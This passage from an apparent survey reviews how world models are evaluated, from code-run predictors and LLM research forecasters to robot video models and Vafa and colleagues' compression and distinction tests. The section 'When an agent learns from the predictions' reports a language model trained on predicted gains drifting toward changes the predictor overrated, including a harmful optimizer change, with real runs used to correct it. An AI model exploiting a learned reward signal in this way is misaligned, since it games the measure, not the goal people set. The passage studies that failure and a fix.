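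An agent can also use a predicted error message to work out what to fix, which it can't do with a probability alone. In a separate test, a language model combined four candidates into a new program. The results averaged 20.6 when the model saw the predicted outputs and 14.0 when it saw only the code. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the best possible use of the inputs. The language model used its inputs much less well than that, and the predictions gave it access to what MLE-World had learned from half a million runs.

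MLE-World's main limitation, like ForeCritic's, is that it was trained and tested on the same tasks. On three new tasks, its accuracy was 53.3%, still above DeepSeek's 42.1%.

A world model can predict accurately how a program will run and still be poor at choosing the better of two programs. DSWorld, developed by Yang, Liu and Liu, who later worked on ForeCritic, predicted whether code would run with 95.0% accuracy and identified the type of error with 92.2% accuracy. On Zheng and colleagues' pairs, it chose the better program only 51.8% of the time. DSWorld's developers still report that it made agents' searches three to six times faster with competitive results, perhaps because avoiding crashes and long runs is useful in itself.

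Past results can help more than extra reasoning. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much a proposed change would improve a system. Across five research settings, the average rank correlation between predicted and real gains was 0.51 without past results and 0.77 with results from the same setting. When the model chose 3 of 16 proposals, the gain lost by missing the best one was 58% smaller with past results. In one setting, raising reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. This is consistent with the theorem, because past results are additional inputs and so raise the limit on what a selector can achieve.

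These experiments also support the case for a general model. The same language model predicted training loss, mathematics accuracy and inference speed without retraining. Results from other settings raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, although Wang and colleagues tested this only among similar language-model training setups. Their "research world model" predicts a gain rather than a full run, so it is closer to a World Reward Model than its name suggests.

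### When an agent learns from the predictions

A predictor that ranks an agent's current proposals well can fail once the agent trains on its predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose changes to other language models, with a reward based on the gain that a second model predicted from 100 real results. During training, the proposals shifted towards changes that the predictor overrated, a case of model exploitation. The predictor's accuracy on pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, well below chance. One harmful optimizer change, which the predictor rated as an improvement, rose from 30% to 79% of the proposals for the model it applied to.

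Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by periodically running the highest-rated proposals and giving the predictor the results. Accuracy then stayed at 61% or above, and the share of the harmful optimizer change fell to 8%. The average real improvement was 0.017 bits per byte with this method, compared with 0.011 when the researchers ran randomly chosen proposals instead.

In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) also kept some real runs when they trained research agents on predicted scores. They ran about 10% of the groups of programs and used the results to correct the predictions for the rest. Training was three to four times faster than with real runs alone, and the agents did at least as well.

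Choosing between programs directly does not remove the need to correct the search with real results. When AIDE and ML-Master use ForeCritic, they run no programs until the search is over, so no real result can correct the search if ForeCritic overrates a program.

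## Proposals for testing world models by the decisions they support

ForeCritic's developers measured how often it picked the better of two programs. Other groups measured whether a model ranks plans correctly. World-in-World and WorldArena measured whether an agent succeeds when it relies on the model. These results are hard to compare because each group chose its own test. Yu and colleagues propose a common procedure for models that guide robots and other embodied agents. The tester first states what the model is for, then measures how well it serves that purpose.

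### Eight levels of evidence

They sort existing measures into eight levels. The higher the level, the more directly a good score supports using the model for decisions:

| Level | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the video look real? | FVD |
| L1 | Does the prediction match a recorded future? | PSNR |
| L2 | Does the video fit the instruction and the scene? | A vision-language model's rating |
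| L3 | Does it obey basic physics? | Score on questions about the video's physics |
| L4 | Does changing the action have the right effect? | Predicted and real differences between two actions |
| L5 | Does the model predict reward or success? | Error in the predicted success rate |
| L6 | Does it rank policies correctly? | Share of policy pairs in the right order |
| L7 | Does using it improve decisions? | Real reward gained by optimising a policy in the model |

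A model does not have to pass the levels in order. A latent model that produces no images has no score at L0, but it may still plan well.

Yu and colleagues argue that L4 is often the first real test for decisions, because a model can score well on the lower levels while ignoring the action. Suppose, in an invented example, that nearly all recordings show a robot gripping a block firmly and lifting it 20 cm. A model that shows the block rising whatever the gripper does will match most of them. To test L4, the tester starts from the same position twice, tries a firm grip (action a) and a loose one (action a′), and compares

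real effect = d(outcome of a, outcome of a′)

predicted effect = d(predicted outcome of a, predicted outcome of a′)

where d is the distance between two outcomes on variables that matter to the task, such as the block's height. If the loose grip leaves the block on the table, the real effect is 20 cm and the predicted effect is zero. A model that confused the two grips would also predict an effect of 20 cm, so the tester has to measure the error in each predicted outcome as well.

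### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Yu and colleagues call it a "claim/evidence mismatch" when people use low-level results to support a stronger claim. Their survey gives the example of WorldModelBench, which judges video generators "as world models" by how well their videos follow instructions and obey physics. These scores are informative about video generation but do not show that a model can rank or improve robot policies.

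World4RL, which refines robot policies inside a video world model, reports image scores for the model and success rates for the finished policies. The success rates are relevant to decisions, but they also depend on the optimiser and the training data. The image scores do not show how much the world model contributed to the success rates, because they do not test how it responds to actions.

The survey covers roughly forty papers whose models are meant for decisions or robot training. Only about a dozen measured how well the model ranks policies, and essentially none measured how much it overestimates the performance of policies optimised against it. Yu and colleagues based these counts on the metrics listed in the survey's tables, so they may have missed measurements in some papers' appendices.

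### The benchmark protocol

The developer first declares the tasks, policy type, available actions, planning horizon and intended use. If the model is only meant to generate video, L0 to L3 may be enough.

To test a decision model, the tester gathers four groups of policies: those that produced the training data, fixed policies ranging from weak to strong, policies that behave differently from the training data, and policies optimised inside the model. The tester also creates action branches (sometimes called counterfactual branches) by returning the environment to the same state and trying different actions. These branches provide the L4 score. The tester reports L0 to L3 scores only as diagnostics.

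Next comes closed-loop testing, in which the policies run both in the real environment and inside the model. Here are invented results for the block-lifting robot:

| Policy | Real success | Success in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 85% |
| B | 60% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 45% |
| D | 20% | 50% |
| Optimised in the model | 50% | 95% |

The model's average error for the four fixed policies is 12.5 percentage points. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, a ranking accuracy of 83%.

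Next, the tester optimises a policy inside the model using a fixed method and budget, then runs it in reality. The last row shows the result. For a developer who started with policy B, using the model lowered real success by 10 points. Tests of the fixed policies gave little warning of this drop because an optimiser can reach situations that none of those policies visited.

The tester then searches for plans that the model overrates and carries out a safe subset of them. On real robots, this test may miss the model's worst mistakes because some plans are too dangerous to try.

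To discourage overfitting, the organisers keep some tasks and policies hidden until the final test. They publish confidence intervals and a separate score for each level. If the organisers need a single overall score, Yu and colleagues suggest setting it to zero for any model that fails a minimum standard at L4, L5 or L6, however good its images are. Their illustrative standards for tabletop robots are 70% accuracy in ordering the effects of actions, a calibration error of at most 0.15 for predicted success, and 75% ranking accuracy. The model in the table would pass the last two.

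For real robots, they propose a smaller version with a few action branches, three to five fixed policies, and a check of whether the plans the model ranks highest actually work. With so few policies, a model can get a high ranking score by luck. One that ranked policies at random would reach at least 75% accuracy about 17% of the time with three or four policies, and about 12% of the time with five.

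### Exploitability and calibration

The exploitability gap is the optimised policy's value in the model minus its value in the real environment. In the table it is 45 points. In Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, it was 1,893 time steps at the simulator's lowest temperature.

A small gap does not guarantee a good policy. At a temperature of 1.30 the gap was only −21, but the agent played better at 1.15, where the gap was −174. A positive gap also does not prove that the agent chose badly, since the optimizer's curse can produce one by itself. The gap is therefore most useful alongside the real improvement over the starting policy.

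Tests can check the calibration of both a model's forecasts and its uncertainty estimates. Forecasts of success are calibrated if plans with a predicted success rate of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Uncertainty estimates are useful if the model's errors are small when its stated uncertainty is low. To check this, the tester can have the planner reject uncertain plans and see whether real results improve. The tests should include plans chosen by an optimiser, because a model that is well calibrated on average can still be overconfident about those plans.

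### Having the language model plan by itself

If optimisation inside a world model gives a poor policy, the fault may lie with the optimiser rather than the model. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoided a separate planner by having the language model choose actions as well as predict their results. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 31 text games, with tasks such as washing clothes and forging a key. The prompts included the rules, and a handwritten program for each game supplied a correct sequence of actions.

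In the first task, policy verification, the real game runs the start of a correct sequence and the language model simulates the rest. The model has to predict the final score, whether the game is over and whether the player has won. For action proposal, the language model suggests up to ten useful actions from the 500 to 800 typically available, and the researchers check whether the program's next action is among them. For policy planning, the model repeatedly chooses an action and predicts its result. The researchers then try the finished plan in the real game.

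GPT-4o generally did better than GPT-4o-mini. Verification became less accurate as the simulated part grew longer, but the number of steps in a task only weakly predicted its difficulty. A few key steps, where the models rarely proposed the right action, mattered more. Yang and colleagues inferred this from the accuracy at each step and did not test the effect of correcting only those steps.

Average accuracy per step can be a misleading measure of how often a model will complete a task. Suppose a model gets nine steps of a ten-step task right 99% of the time and the remaining step right 20% of the time. If the errors are independent and the model cannot recover from them, it completes the task only 18% of the time, although its average accuracy per step is 91%. With 99% accuracy at every step, it would complete even a twenty-step task 82% of the time.

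In some games, such as one about making a campfire, GPT-4o's first suggestion at the key step was often wrong, but the right action was among its ten suggestions. Searching over several suggestions might therefore help. Yang and colleagues tested planning with only one suggestion per step.

A more serious gap in their verification task, which they acknowledge, is that it includes only correct plans. A model that predicted success for every plan could get a perfect score, yet a planner using it would accept bad plans too. The action test, by contrast, counts a good action as wrong if the handwritten program would have done something else.

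### Whether a model recognises the same state

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used two tests to check whether a model keeps track of the state of the world. They studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as street maps and board games. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal for both. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations for the two taxis. The distinction test checks whether the model recognises continuations that are legal from one state but not from another.

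Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can miss errors in its world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two different states of such a game, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, but that sequence may be long.

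For the main experiment, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan. One training set contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths after random changes to street lengths, and the third contained random walks. All three models proposed a legal next turn almost every time, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The researchers then forced random detours, with the given probability at each step:

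| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Tests on the board game Othello gave a similar result. A model trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. Both always produced valid games when their moves were left unchanged. When random legal moves were substituted 10% of the time, the championship model produced valid games in 5% of cases and the synthetic model in 97%.

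A low compression score does not always mean poor decisions, since the random-walk model scored only 0.50 but handled most detours. The test is strict because a pair of routes fails completely if even one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one route but not the other.

### What later work found

Later training methods raised the scores. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reached a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi data by also training the model to predict its own next internal representation. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) improved compression and the handling of detours by training models to predict several turns ahead. Vafa and colleagues had counted a turn as acceptable if the model gave it a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative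 Model* (2026) introduced a test that doesn't need such a cut-off.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) shows that a low compression score does not necessarily mean a model failed to encode that two routes reach the same place. With pairs of routes held fixed, moving the destination farther away reduced compression from 0.983 to 0.167, although the correct shared intersection could still be decoded from the model's internal activity in 99.8% of cases. The model often lost track of its position later, on long and unfamiliar continuations. Compression still tracked a failure that matters for navigation, since it had a correlation of −0.957 with the rate of illegal moves across seven ranges of distance.

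### Objections to decision-based tests

A decision test scores a model together with a planner, a task and a reward. Chang and colleagues found that planning helped one agent and hurt another, even though the second had the more accurate model, so the same world model might look good with one planner and bad with another. Yu and colleagues reply that a model's fidelity depends on its use, and that stating the use and fixing the optimiser makes results easier to interpret. This answer suits a developer who already knows which planner the agent will use, but a benchmark meant for many developers should test each model with several planners.

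The number of trials required is a harder problem. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 trials. Five policies would need more than 1,900, which is easy in a fast simulator but slow on a robot. Yu and colleagues concede that their recommendations are partly aspirational for real robots. They accept image scores as a quicker substitute if someone has shown that these scores predict usefulness in that setting.

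A poor result may also leave the developer unsure what to fix. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) treats an agent's performance in the real world as the best test of its model, but notes that this performance reveals little about specific failures. Tests of action effects, predicted rewards and policy rankings help narrow down the cause, as do experiments like those of Jia and colleagues, who tested the predictions, cost function and search separately.

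Success on one task may not carry over to another. The shortest-path taxi model passed a decision test by finding valid routes 99% of the time, but even rare detours made it fail on almost a third of trips. Testing with hidden tasks and unfamiliar policies helps reveal such weaknesses, but only if they resemble the changes the agent will meet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests what a model has learned more generally, by checking whether it extrapolates from a small amount of new information according to the true rules. Models that did better on this test also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on those rules.

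Yu and colleagues claim that image scores can rank models in the wrong order. They answer readers who may find it obvious that a model built for decisions should be tested on decisions by saying that this claim is empirical. Their evidence from recent video models is still limited, since WorldArena's practical tests covered only six models.

### Uses for accuracy scores

Accuracy scores remain useful for finding faults. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that evidence about a model's predictions can locate a defect but does not establish how the defect affects decisions. If a robot keeps dropping blocks, the error in predicted gripper position may reveal the cause, which the success rate cannot show. Reporting errors separately for each variable and situation makes faults easier to find than reporting one average.

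Measures of prediction accuracy also take little compute, so a developer can calculate them throughout training and catch a broken model before running it on a robot. If the agent's goals may change, broad accuracy prepares it better than a high score on one task.
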